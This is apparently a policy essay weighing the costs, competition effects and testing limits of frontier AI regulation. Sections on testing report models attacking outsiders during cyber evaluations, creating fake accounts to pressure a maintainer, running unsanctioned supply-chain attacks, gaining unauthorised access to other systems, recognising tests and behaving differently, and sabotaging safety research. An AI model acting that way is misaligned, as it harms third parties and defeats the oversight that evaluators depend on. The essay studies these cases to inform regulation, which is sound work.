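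| Rule | Estimated cost | Who made the estimate | Does it concern frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | $21,874–$32,810 per business in the first year | State economists | No |
| California AB 1018, automated decisions | Mostly $2–6 million per company over ten years | Language models | No |
| Proposed federal reporting rule | 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 each if 15 companies report | US Commerce Department | Yes, but for reporting only |
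| New York RAISE Act, 2025 version | 1,070–2,810 hours in the first year, then 280–1,600 a year | Language models | Yes |
| EU AI Act, quality management for high-risk systems | €193,000–330,000 to set up | Study for the European Commission | No |

The RAISE figures are the most relevant to current law. For AB 1018, one of the language models assumed that compliance staff cost $150–250 an hour. At those rates, the first year under the RAISE Act would cost between about $160,000 and $700,000. The higher amount is 0.14% of $500 million, the revenue at which most of New York's duties now begin. If the estimate is roughly right, a disclosure law like this would hardly change which companies can compete at the frontier.

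The estimate counts hours of work but leaves out the price of computing and outside testers. None of the figures in the table covers a full set of tests for dangerous abilities, which could well cost more than the paperwork. An approval regime would also add the cost of waiting. The $5 million in the example is a round number used for convenience, not an estimate for any real law.

Rinehart argues that the language models' answers show official estimates to be too low, but this holds better for later years than for the first. ChatGPT's first-year estimates were 80–300 hours for the California automated-decision rules, mostly below the state's range, and 280 hours for the federal reporting rule, compared with the official 333. Claude's figure for the federal rule was 1,140 hours. For AB 1018, the highest ten-year estimate was more than 13 times the lowest. Even agreement between several models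 would be weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible figure for a compliance department without having observed one.

Official estimates of compliance costs are not very reliable. Rinehart cites a review in which the US Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, examined 200 government paperwork estimates. It found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Several trade groups complained that the estimate of 5,000 hours for the federal reporting rule was far too low. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested a cost of $570,000–$815,500 a year for each company, though the payments company was not a frontier developer.

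The California research supports the argument about small companies in one respect, which the official averages don't show. Small companies may have to hire contractors for work that large ones can give to their own employees. Rinehart found a market rate of $395 an hour for the kind of programmer the state had priced at $91.14. At the market rate, the same 240–360 hours would cost $94,800–$142,200.

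Some compliance costs, however, grow with the number of automated systems an organisation has to assess. The University of California's very large health system expected AB 1018 to cost it $42 million at first and about $24 million a year afterwards, while California's State Controller's Office expected to spend around $3.6 million over several years. Costs that grow with use favour large companies much less than fixed costs do.

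### The dispute over the EU's figures

A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Brussels think tank the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), estimated compliance costs and began an argument that critics of AI rules still repeat. The Center for Data Innovation used the study's figures to predict that the AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. The Center also calculated that a business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system and lose 40% of its profit.

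The CEPS researchers replied that their higher figures described a company with none of the required procedures in place, and that only high-risk systems would face the costs. Many companies already have some form of quality management, so multiplying the full cost by the whole AI market gives far too large a total. The figure for a single small business is more defensible, because a start-up may have to build all these procedures from scratch. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, and the estimate does not cover the cost of testing a frontier model.

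In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) examined how developers who share their work openly have responded to the Act. They searched more than 4.2 million pages describing models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Only 1,394 pages, or 0.033%, mentioned the Act in a relevant way. Most of those briefly stated that the owner complied or that users were responsible for complying.

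The small number of developers who mention the Act is only limited evidence that it isn't overwhelming small developers. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues counted references to the law, not costs or departures, and their data could not include developers who never published a model. Free open-source models without systemic risk are also partially exempt, so their developers need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Some developers may not know about the rules, and others may wrongly believe themselves exempt. One owner claimed an exemption based on a computing figure that appears in the Commission's non-binding guidance but not in the Act's definition.

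The study did find one clear withdrawal. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image models, retired them partly to prepare for the Act and partly to tidy up their range. One example involving superseded products cannot show that rules commonly lead to the withdrawal of open models.

### Why a company might ask for regulation

Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that requiring a licence before release would create a barrier to entry, because Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the fixed cost of an official review more easily than a start-up can. Lyons adds that meeting the licensing requirements would force companies to make their products more alike, leaving them fewer ways to compete.

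On this view, it is not very surprising that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023. Lyons quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's observation that utility companies had often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition". Lyons does not accuse Altman of insincerity. A company can sincerely fear a technology and also profit from a rule that stops others from building it.

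*Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for state laws that were hurting start-ups. By March 2026 he had softened the charge a little. He still objected to a "permissioning regime" but thought Anthropic's motives might be ideological, according to the advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026).

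Sacks has interests too. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted that he and other White House AI advisers came from wealthy Silicon Valley circles, and asked whether that made the accusation hypocritical. It raised a similar question about Anthropic, which expresses fear of AI while raising and spending billions to advance it. Because motives are hard to prove, it is more useful to judge a proposal by which companies would have to pay and whether smaller ones could still reach the frontier.

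### Amodei's November plan and Sacks's reply

Dario Amodei's latest proposal would cost developers much more than the state laws do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and controls on the pace of frontier development. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or release.

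According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the plan, government agencies or private testers they license would carry out the tests. The evaluators inside companies would resemble bank examiners. To control the pace, Amodei would rather stop models that reach a certain level of ability without matching safeguards than limit computing power. Parekh concludes that, together, these powers come close to requiring a licence to train a model.

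In the reply that VandeHei and Allen quote, Sacks explained the charge of regulatory capture by describing the plan's requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell a single family of models. Sacks argued that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

Sacks is right that evaluators, audits and repeated assessments are largely fixed costs. Whether these costs would apply to small custom models depends on the law's definitions. Many businesses adapt a large model to their own needs, and testing would be very expensive for them if the law treated every adapted copy as a new frontier model. They would be exempt if it covered only the original developer.

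According to Kahn, Amodei had answered the general accusation in August by saying that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the leading companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. This is a good answer for start-ups that build on someone else's model or train a modest one, but it is less convincing for one that wants to overtake Anthropic, because it would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious rival.

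Kahn also defends regulation by pointing to San Francisco's restaurants, which follow more rules than AI companies do under federal law and still number more than 3,000. Large chains probably find compliance easier, but there is plenty of competition. The comparison shows that fixed costs do not have to destroy a market, but it is weak evidence about frontier AI, where the enormous cost of computing already limits the field to a few companies. Compliance is also a smaller barrier there than critics suggest, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can usually afford several million dollars for testing, although it may not be able to withstand months of delay.

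Exempting smaller companies to protect competition could leave dangerous models untested. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that people can download and alter. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by basing the threshold on a model's abilities instead of the company's size, but they would then have to test small models to find out which ones it covers.

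### Do large companies behave as the argument predicts?

For years, most large AI companies did not support costly rules that might have protected them from start-ups. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that was stricter than SB 53. The Decoder reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 publicly, while OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it". The companies evidently expected these rules to cost them more than they would gain from weaker competition.

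Their position has since shifted. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI may become, the same day Amodei published the new plan. But Parekh notes that OpenAI's proposal did not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement. A company can gain a reputation for caution from such a proposal without accepting an enforceable rule.

Research on industry influence suggests that companies may be more interested in weak rules than in strict ones. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. These expert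 opinions predate the events of 2026 and do not measure influence, but they show that capture need not take the form Sacks describes.

Anthropic's draft bill is a clear case of a company trying to set the agenda. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes the confidential draft, which would let officials block a model only if it threatened deaths, injuries or damage on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic. Such a high bar would protect both start-ups and Anthropic from most interventions.

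Some supporters of regulation are suspicious for this reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supports regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

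Two other arguments about regulatory capture do not depend on compliance costs. One concerns an agreement between AI companies to slow down. The columnist Erick Erickson notes in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) that Amodei's September essay asked the government to mediate or enable talks between the companies for antitrust reasons. If rivals agree how fast each may advance, they can protect their positions even when following the agreement costs nothing. This is a stronger competition objection than the one about compliance costs, though it is weaker against limits that Congress sets and an agency applies to everyone.

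The other concern is who runs the tests. In his September essay, Amodei named METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as the kind of group that should work inside companies. Sacks replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Even a cheap test could favour one company if people with ties to that company ran it, so a law would need rules on conflicts of interest like those in the Illinois act.

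Erickson would rely more on lawsuits, because damages grow with the harm a product does, while an audit costs a small company as much as a large one. Erickson also complained that the September essay ignored product liability. Amodei addressed this in November, writing in his new plan that complying with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability" and that states should remain free to go further than federal law in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company mainly seeking to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for either, although both would also expose its smaller competitors to lawsuits and state rules.

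## Whether tests can show that a model is safe

A safety review can prevent harm only if its tests find dangers. Critics doubt that tests can do this reliably for a general-purpose model, and they fear that an official pass would make people less careful. Few supporters of testing think it can prove a model safe. Most hope to find particular hazards early enough to act on them, which is a more modest aim and easier to defend.

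### How a dangerous-capability test works

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm. Testers choose a hazard, write tasks that represent it, draw out the model's best performance, compare the result with a threshold and decide what to do, and each of these steps can go wrong.

Testers can only look for hazards they have thought of. For example, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), the American executive order of June 2026 told the National Security Agency and other bodies to develop a benchmark, or standard set of tests, for advanced cyber abilities. A model that scores low on that benchmark could still give expert help with a biological weapon.

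The tasks are substitutes for real attacks, because nobody can let a model attack a working hospital to see if it succeeds. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, acknowledged that its practice networks had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that broke into them might therefore fail against a well-protected company. Tests for biological weapons can also overstate the danger. OpenAI once studied whether language models gave people better information about biological threats than the internet did. As Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI safety is not a model property*, an attacker also needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill. The study did not examine whether a model helps with those.

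Researchers call the next step elicitation. A determined attacker will try to get around a model's refusals and may spend a lot of money, so testers have to try hard too. AISI gives models access to the open internet and switches off some safety filters, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better the more computing it could use during a task, and it was still improving at 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), the most AISI tried. Testers who used fewer tokens would have underestimated the model, and a wealthy attacker might get more out of it than AISI did.

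Testing under these conditions can itself be dangerous. AISI (2026) reported that models took unauthorised action against real people during its cyber tests in July 2026. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No one was harmed, but a law that requires more of these tests should also require secure places to run them.

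A test score means little until someone decides what score is too high. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend looking at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with older models and other tools. A model that explains what any textbook explains adds almost none. But outsiders cannot judge a threshold that officials keep secret, and the process for designating a "covered frontier model" under the June order may be classified, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute complained in TMD's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public cannot check whether the benchmarks are good or even relevant. A published hacking test could give attackers ideas and let developers train their models to do well on it, which would justify keeping the questions secret but hardly the general standard.

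A test score is not enough to decide whether or how to release a model. A model that can find flaws in software could help attackers, but it also helps the people who repair those flaws. If testers switched off the safety filters, their result does not describe the product that the public would use, so someone has to test the filters separately. The developer can then strengthen the filters, limit who has access, warn potential victims or withhold the model. A low score is harder to act on, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to bring it out.

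### How much a pass lowers the risk

Suppose that 2% of models are dangerous, as in the earlier example of a review's costs, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous, and the test flags 16 of them and passes four. Of the 980 safe models, it flags 98 and passes 882. The chance that a model is dangerous is therefore 4 ÷ 886, or about 0.45%, if it passes and 16 ÷ 114, or about 14%, if it is flagged.

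In general, with p for the share of models that are dangerous, t for the share of those that the test catches and f for the share of safe models that it wrongly flags:

Risk after a pass = p × (1 − t) ÷ [p × (1 − t) + (1 − p) × (1 − f)]

| Dangerous models that the test catches | Dangerous models that pass, out of 20 | Risk after a pass | Flagged models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.45% | 14% |
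| 40% | 12 | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| 30% | 14 | 1.6% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 18 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

If the test flags 30% of dangerous models, a pass hardly changes the original 2% risk. If it flags only 10%, it flags safe models just as often, so its result provides no information.

Critics, including Lyons, call this a "false sense of security". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, uses the same phrase in a May 2026 news item that Encode, an AI advocacy group, reprinted. He argues that testers can learn only so much in a laboratory about a general-purpose technology that people will use in many different places. But a weak test increases danger if people respond to a pass by dropping other precautions, not merely because it is weak.

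That response would have to be much larger to cancel the benefit of a strong test than that of a weak one. Suppose developers in the example fix or withhold every flagged model. With the 80% test, four dangerous models reach the public instead of 20, so each would have to do five times as much harm as before. With the 30% test, 14 reach the public, and each would have to do only 43% more harm. The objection is therefore serious when the test is weak and officials present a pass as proof of safety.

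False alarms in the example would also leave 98 developers of safe models facing a delay or a demand for changes. A second, independent test of the same quality would flag about 13 of the 16 dangerous models again and about 10 of the 98 safe ones, so more than half of the models that failed twice would be dangerous. But if only those models were held back, about seven dangerous models would get through instead of four. Two real tests may well make the same mistakes, in which case the second adds less than this calculation suggests.

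Nobody knows the true percentages for frontier models. To measure how many dangerous models a test catches, researchers would need a collection of models already known to be dangerous, including some that are dangerous in ways no test has yet found.

### Why a model is harder to test than a medicine

Research on the economics of drug and device review gives some evidence about the losses caused by delay, but it does not show that the same kind of trial would work for AI. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) distinguishes managing risk, where people can estimate the probability of a danger, from managing uncertainty, where they may not even know what could happen. Lyons treats medicines as a case of risk, because a drug's chemistry does not change and researchers can measure its dangers, and general-purpose AI models as a case of uncertainty. A language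 model's behavior depends on billions of parameters and on an almost unlimited variety of requests.

A drug trial gives a set dose to patients with a particular disease, so doctors can then expect roughly similar results in similar patients. Testers cannot draw an equivalent sample of everything people might ask a model to do, particularly since people invent new uses after its release. Lyons adds that developers still cannot predict or eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, so officials could hardly certify the whole model as safe.

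That is a good argument against a general certificate but a poor one against testing, because researchers can measure how often a model hallucinates even if they cannot make it stop. Howell is right that regulation cannot prevent harms nobody can know about beforehand, but people already know about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The contrast with medicine is also too sharp, since doctors often discover a drug's rare side effects only after regulators approve it. Howell accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns how to use AI, and prefers rules for specific uses. This makes sense for mistakes that people can notice and correct, but much less sense for an attack that kills dozens of people the first time it happens.

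Carpenter (2024), in an essay on approval regulation, also argues that the product officials would be approving is hard to define, that harm could spread from one place to another, and that many developers could build models without anyone noticing. Just Security adds that a model's behaviour changes with fine-tuning, with malicious instructions from outside and with the other systems it connects to. A business can alter an approved model within days, whereas a factory can make the same approved pill for years. Carpenter reaches a narrower conclusion than Lyons. The essay concludes that a simple copy of drug approval would fit frontier AI badly, but that research might still find a suitable mixture of approval and other regulation.

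### Whether safety depends on the model or its setting

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would apply even if testers could measure a model's abilities perfectly, because whether an output is harmful often depends on facts the model does not have. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a malicious link, may look exactly like an ordinary message about a deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model does not have access to. A model that refused to write any email that could be used for phishing would be useless for marketing.

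Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about bioterrorism and disinformation. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask are about biology in general. Even a model that never produced a falsehood could help with disinformation, because someone can put an accurate summary in a misleading context. They cite research in which true but misleading material increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false material did. They want most defences to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They would still test models, mainly for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

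The setting also matters when nobody intends harm. The Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the same two researchers, describes a tool from the health software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Safety engineers try to avoid this by assessing a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that means particular roads, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this downstream safety and contrasts it with upstream work on frontier models, which examines whether a model could, in any setting, explain how to make a bomb or escape human control.

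*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the 2024 essay, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made exceptions for material such as child sexual abuse images, which is harmful whatever the user does with it. They also thought their argument applied less to accidents than to misuse.

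That qualification matters more now that models carry out long tasks on their own. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether it would attack outsiders while completing a cyber evaluation. Other language models simulated the whole scenario so that no real attack could occur. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked the models to do this. The setting gave them the opportunity, but the difference between their results came from the models themselves.

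The 2024 essay also rated the extra cybersecurity risk from open models as low, a judgement that predates Mythos. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still want a broad range of defences, of which making models behave as intended is only one, and they regard society's resilience as the most neglected. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers AI agents produced. If the gap is real, an automatically marked benchmark could make a model look more dangerous than it would be in a long, messy operation.

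### Training compute as a substitute for danger

Officials cannot test every model thoroughly, so laws identify the models that need attention by their training compute, the computing power used to train them. Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, and compute is easier to measure than danger. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls the method simple but imprecise.

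The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. The paper also lists several ways a dangerous model could stay below a threshold. A model can become more capable by using more compute when it answers, as Mythos Preview did in AISI's tests, and training compute does not include this. A developer can train a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs, which is called distillation. Fine-tuning can also change a model's abilities, but it typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute, so it will rarely take a model over the threshold even where the law counts it.

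A threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI counted only about 18 models above 10²⁵ in May 2026, so for the projection to be right, either growth will have to be very fast or the count missed many models whose developers did not publish how many operations they used. Still, the number of models above these fixed thresholds is clearly rising, which supports Sacks's objection to them.

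Heim and Koessler reply in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute should be one tool among many. They consider it misguided to argue about whether thresholds based on capabilities are better, because regulators can use both. Regulators can use compute to select which models need testing, then use the test results to decide which need stricter treatment. If they select a large model that turns out to be harmless, its developer has only paid for a test. Missing a dangerous small model is worse, and raising or lowering the threshold cannot solve both problems.

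### Models that recognise a test

By 2025, some leading models could already distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use. A model that detects a test could perform below its real ability or behave better than it otherwise would, which makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. Suppose that half of the dangerous models in the earlier example detected the test and passed for that reason. The test would then catch 40% of dangerous models instead of 80%, and the probability that a model that passed is dangerous would rise from 0.45% to 1.3%.

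AISI encountered this problem in 2026 when it tested whether models would undermine AI safety research. Two newer models refused to help with such research much less often than earlier ones had. AISI did not conclude that they would always behave well in real conditions, because they might have detected the evaluation and it had tried only a limited number of scenarios. It also found that Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.7 did not appear to do the same.

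A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in a simulation for AISI. As in the original incident, where the targets were real, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

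Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even if the developer objects that the model knew nobody could get hurt. The July incident supports this advice, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a test can do real damage. Good behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence, since the model may have behaved well for a reason that will not exist after release.

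Newer models did better in follow-up tests, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training may have made the models safer, or they may have been more aware that they were being evaluated, in which case the improvement might disappear in ordinary use. The scores fit both explanations, so testers need more realistic scenarios and evidence from use after release to tell which is correct.

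### Dangers before a model is released

Even a perfect test can come too late if it is required only before release. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues, in the item that Encode reprinted, that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use frontier models internally. A barrier to release would not address those risks, and it would lengthen the period in which a company has an advanced model that the public and independent experts cannot examine.

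Recent accidents support the first part of the argument. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each case, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. An initial search of about 141,000 records missed the case involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic found only later. This suggests that a company can have trouble discovering what its own models have done.

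The second part depends on the design of the review. A 30-day review adds at most 30 days to the wait, and a law could give independent researchers access during that time. An open-ended review that gave access only to government testers would be much worse. Toner would prefer regulators to have an advisory role before release. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA could have used early access to Mythos to help operators of critical infrastructure prepare their defences. That would have been useful whether or not officials could block the model.

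Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, says in the same item that developers should keep monitoring and modifying a model after its release. A rule that requires checks only on release day would not cover the months before it or the years after.

### Better tests, or audits of companies

A Just Security article accepts many of the objections to drug-style approval but makes an exception for cybersecurity. Whether a software vulnerability exists and whether a model exploits it have clear yes-or-no answers. It is harder to establish whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or encourage self-harm. The article therefore argues that the government could make pre-release review mandatory for cyber abilities, using the benchmark that the June order called for.

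The argument is convincing about measurement, but a regulator also has to know what a score means for companies with active defences, which AISI's practice networks lacked. AISI concluded that undefended networks would soon be too easy to distinguish between the most capable models. Regulators would have to keep replacing the benchmark, and a model that passed would still be untested for every other hazard. These limits matter less when a test is used to warn defenders. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra was useful because it found a specific problem before release, even though it did not establish that the model was safe in other respects.

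Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, would focus on the companies that make models instead of the models themselves. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Ball (2026) adds practical reasons in *What Should Be Done*. Companies produce many models, and the computing needed for a given ability falls quickly. Future models may change every day or differ for every user, which would make it hard to say which version had passed a test. Companies' decisions about internal use also matter, and a review of public releases would not cover them.

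Ball would begin with the safety frameworks that companies already publish under state law. Private auditors, certified by the government, would check whether each company follows its framework and how it controls the use of AI to build better AI. Different auditors could specialise in cyber risks, biological risks and internal controls, and some might use AI to monitor a company continuously. Private bodies could pay technical experts more than the civil service can and buy computing power faster. Congress could make certification compulsory. It could instead encourage certification by protecting certified companies from lawsuits, as Ball proposed in 2025, or by having the government buy only from them. Even voluntary certification might be hard to refuse if insurers and large customers insisted on it.

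One weakness is that companies would write the standards auditors judge them by. Ball concedes this but thinks the leading developers currently know the most about what a good standard would contain, and he expects auditors to improve the standards as they gain experience. That is plausible if auditors can publish criticism and demand changes. If they can only confirm that a company followed its own standards, a company with vague standards could pass more easily than one with demanding standards.

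Finding the auditors may be harder. In SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, chief executive Paul Roetzer guesses that America has at most about 500 top AI researchers and asks who would audit a laboratory instead of working in one. Not every audit needs a researcher of that rank, but auditors do have to compete with AI companies for staff. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go into the private sector, and that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. Even METR, an independent evaluator, receives computing credits from companies whose models it tests. Hatheway proposes a network of university and non-profit institutes, with their own computing and stable funding, that would test models before and after release and publish the results.

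Such institutes could work alongside Ball's auditors, who would need good tests anyway. If a company's framework relies on tests that catch only 30% of dangerous models, a model that passes would still have about a 1.6% chance of being dangerous, even if an auditor finds that the company ran every test correctly. The auditor would also have to examine how well the tests work, including how hard the company tried to bring out the model's abilities and what it did when a result was bad.

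## Whether national rules would help foreign and open-weight rivals

A country can enforce its tests only on developers within its reach, and developers elsewhere also make strong models. Critics conclude that rules make a country lose its lead in AI and that, because similar models will be available from abroad, the rules protect nobody. These are separate claims, but critics often treat them as one. Castro makes both in a single paragraph, arguing that American companies would carry the burden of compliance and that people could still download open-weight models released in other countries. President Trump also cited competition with China in May 2026.

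National rules could end the American lead in AI, or they could fail to protect the public, and either can happen without the other. A rule that stopped American companies from training for a year could end the country's lead, yet still protect the public if foreign developers kept their best models closed and well guarded. A two-week review would hardly affect the lead, but it would do little against criminals who could download an equivalent model the following month.

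Castro supports the second claim by comparing AI with end-to-end encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. Restricting the main American providers would not stop determined criminals from finding similar tools elsewhere. The comparison works well for abilities that downloadable models already have, but less well for the newest ones. A small team can build an encrypted app from public mathematics, whereas a frontier model takes enormous computing power and rivals need months to match it. Testing can also prevent accidents caused by the regulated models, even if criminals can get similar models from abroad.

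### Reviews of 30 and 90 days

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open-weight models and closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private, using scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The method finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched or beat an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier.

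Comparing release dates is a better way to see which model the public would have got first than relying on the figure of about three months. That figure suggests that a 90-day review would use up the lead almost exactly, but Moonshot had published Kimi's weights on 4 November, only 64 days after Fable 5.1 reached that level, and the gap then grew by a day every day. The table compares the release dates of five open-weight models with those of the matching closed models, assuming that a review had delayed the closed models and that nothing else had changed.

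| Open-weight model | Closed model's lead at release | With a 30-day review | With a 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | 34 days | Open model first by 26 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days | 41 days | Open model first by 19 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days | 65 days | 5 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days | 100 days | 40 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days | 145 days | 85 days |

A 30-day review would have left the closed model ahead every time. A 90-day review would have put two open models ahead and come close to doing the same for a third. American companies made Llama and Ergo, so American rules could have delayed them too. The three Chinese models therefore better show what happens when the rules don't apply to a rival. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wants reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks", according to Forbes' *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s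 Model To Washington* (2026), which is short enough that the closed model could keep its lead.

Even in the worst row, the American developer would have had its model all along. It would have lost 26 days, during which customers could have tried a free equivalent and some might have stayed with it. Some customers are already switching to open-weight models because of price. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes a Mozilla executive who said cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

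### When delays accumulate

As with the effect on innovation, the damage to a developer's lead depends on whether a review also delays work on the next model. Suppose an American developer is 90 days ahead of a foreign rival that faces no rules. If each release waits 30 days while development continues, the public lead falls to 60 days and stays there. If training has to stop for 30 days with each model, the lead falls to 60 days, then 30, then zero, and the rival is ahead by the fourth model.

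Amodei's proposed speed limit falls between these cases, because researchers could keep working with the old model during the 60- to 90-day wait. The loss therefore depends on how much faster the new model would have made them:

Days lost = w × (1 − 1 ÷ s)

Here w is the wait in days and s is the speed of research with the new model, relative to the old. If the new model would make research 20% faster, a 90-day wait sets research back 15 days, so a 90-day lead lasts for six models. If it would double the speed, the same wait sets research back 45 days, and the lead is gone after two models. The speed limit therefore sets research back further as AI does more of the work, which is also when its supporters think it most necessary.

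All this assumes that a company without restrictions makes steady progress. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A slower, more careful developer might avoid some of these setbacks and lose little time overall. That is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from one company's bad year, and nobody knows how many of the setbacks a slower pace would have prevented.

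### Computing power, chips and copying

Parrack argues that America's roughly ninefold advantage over China in computing power matters more than a few months' lead in research. A leading American laboratory has around 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On that estimate, the laboratory could use part of its lead for safety and still keep pace.

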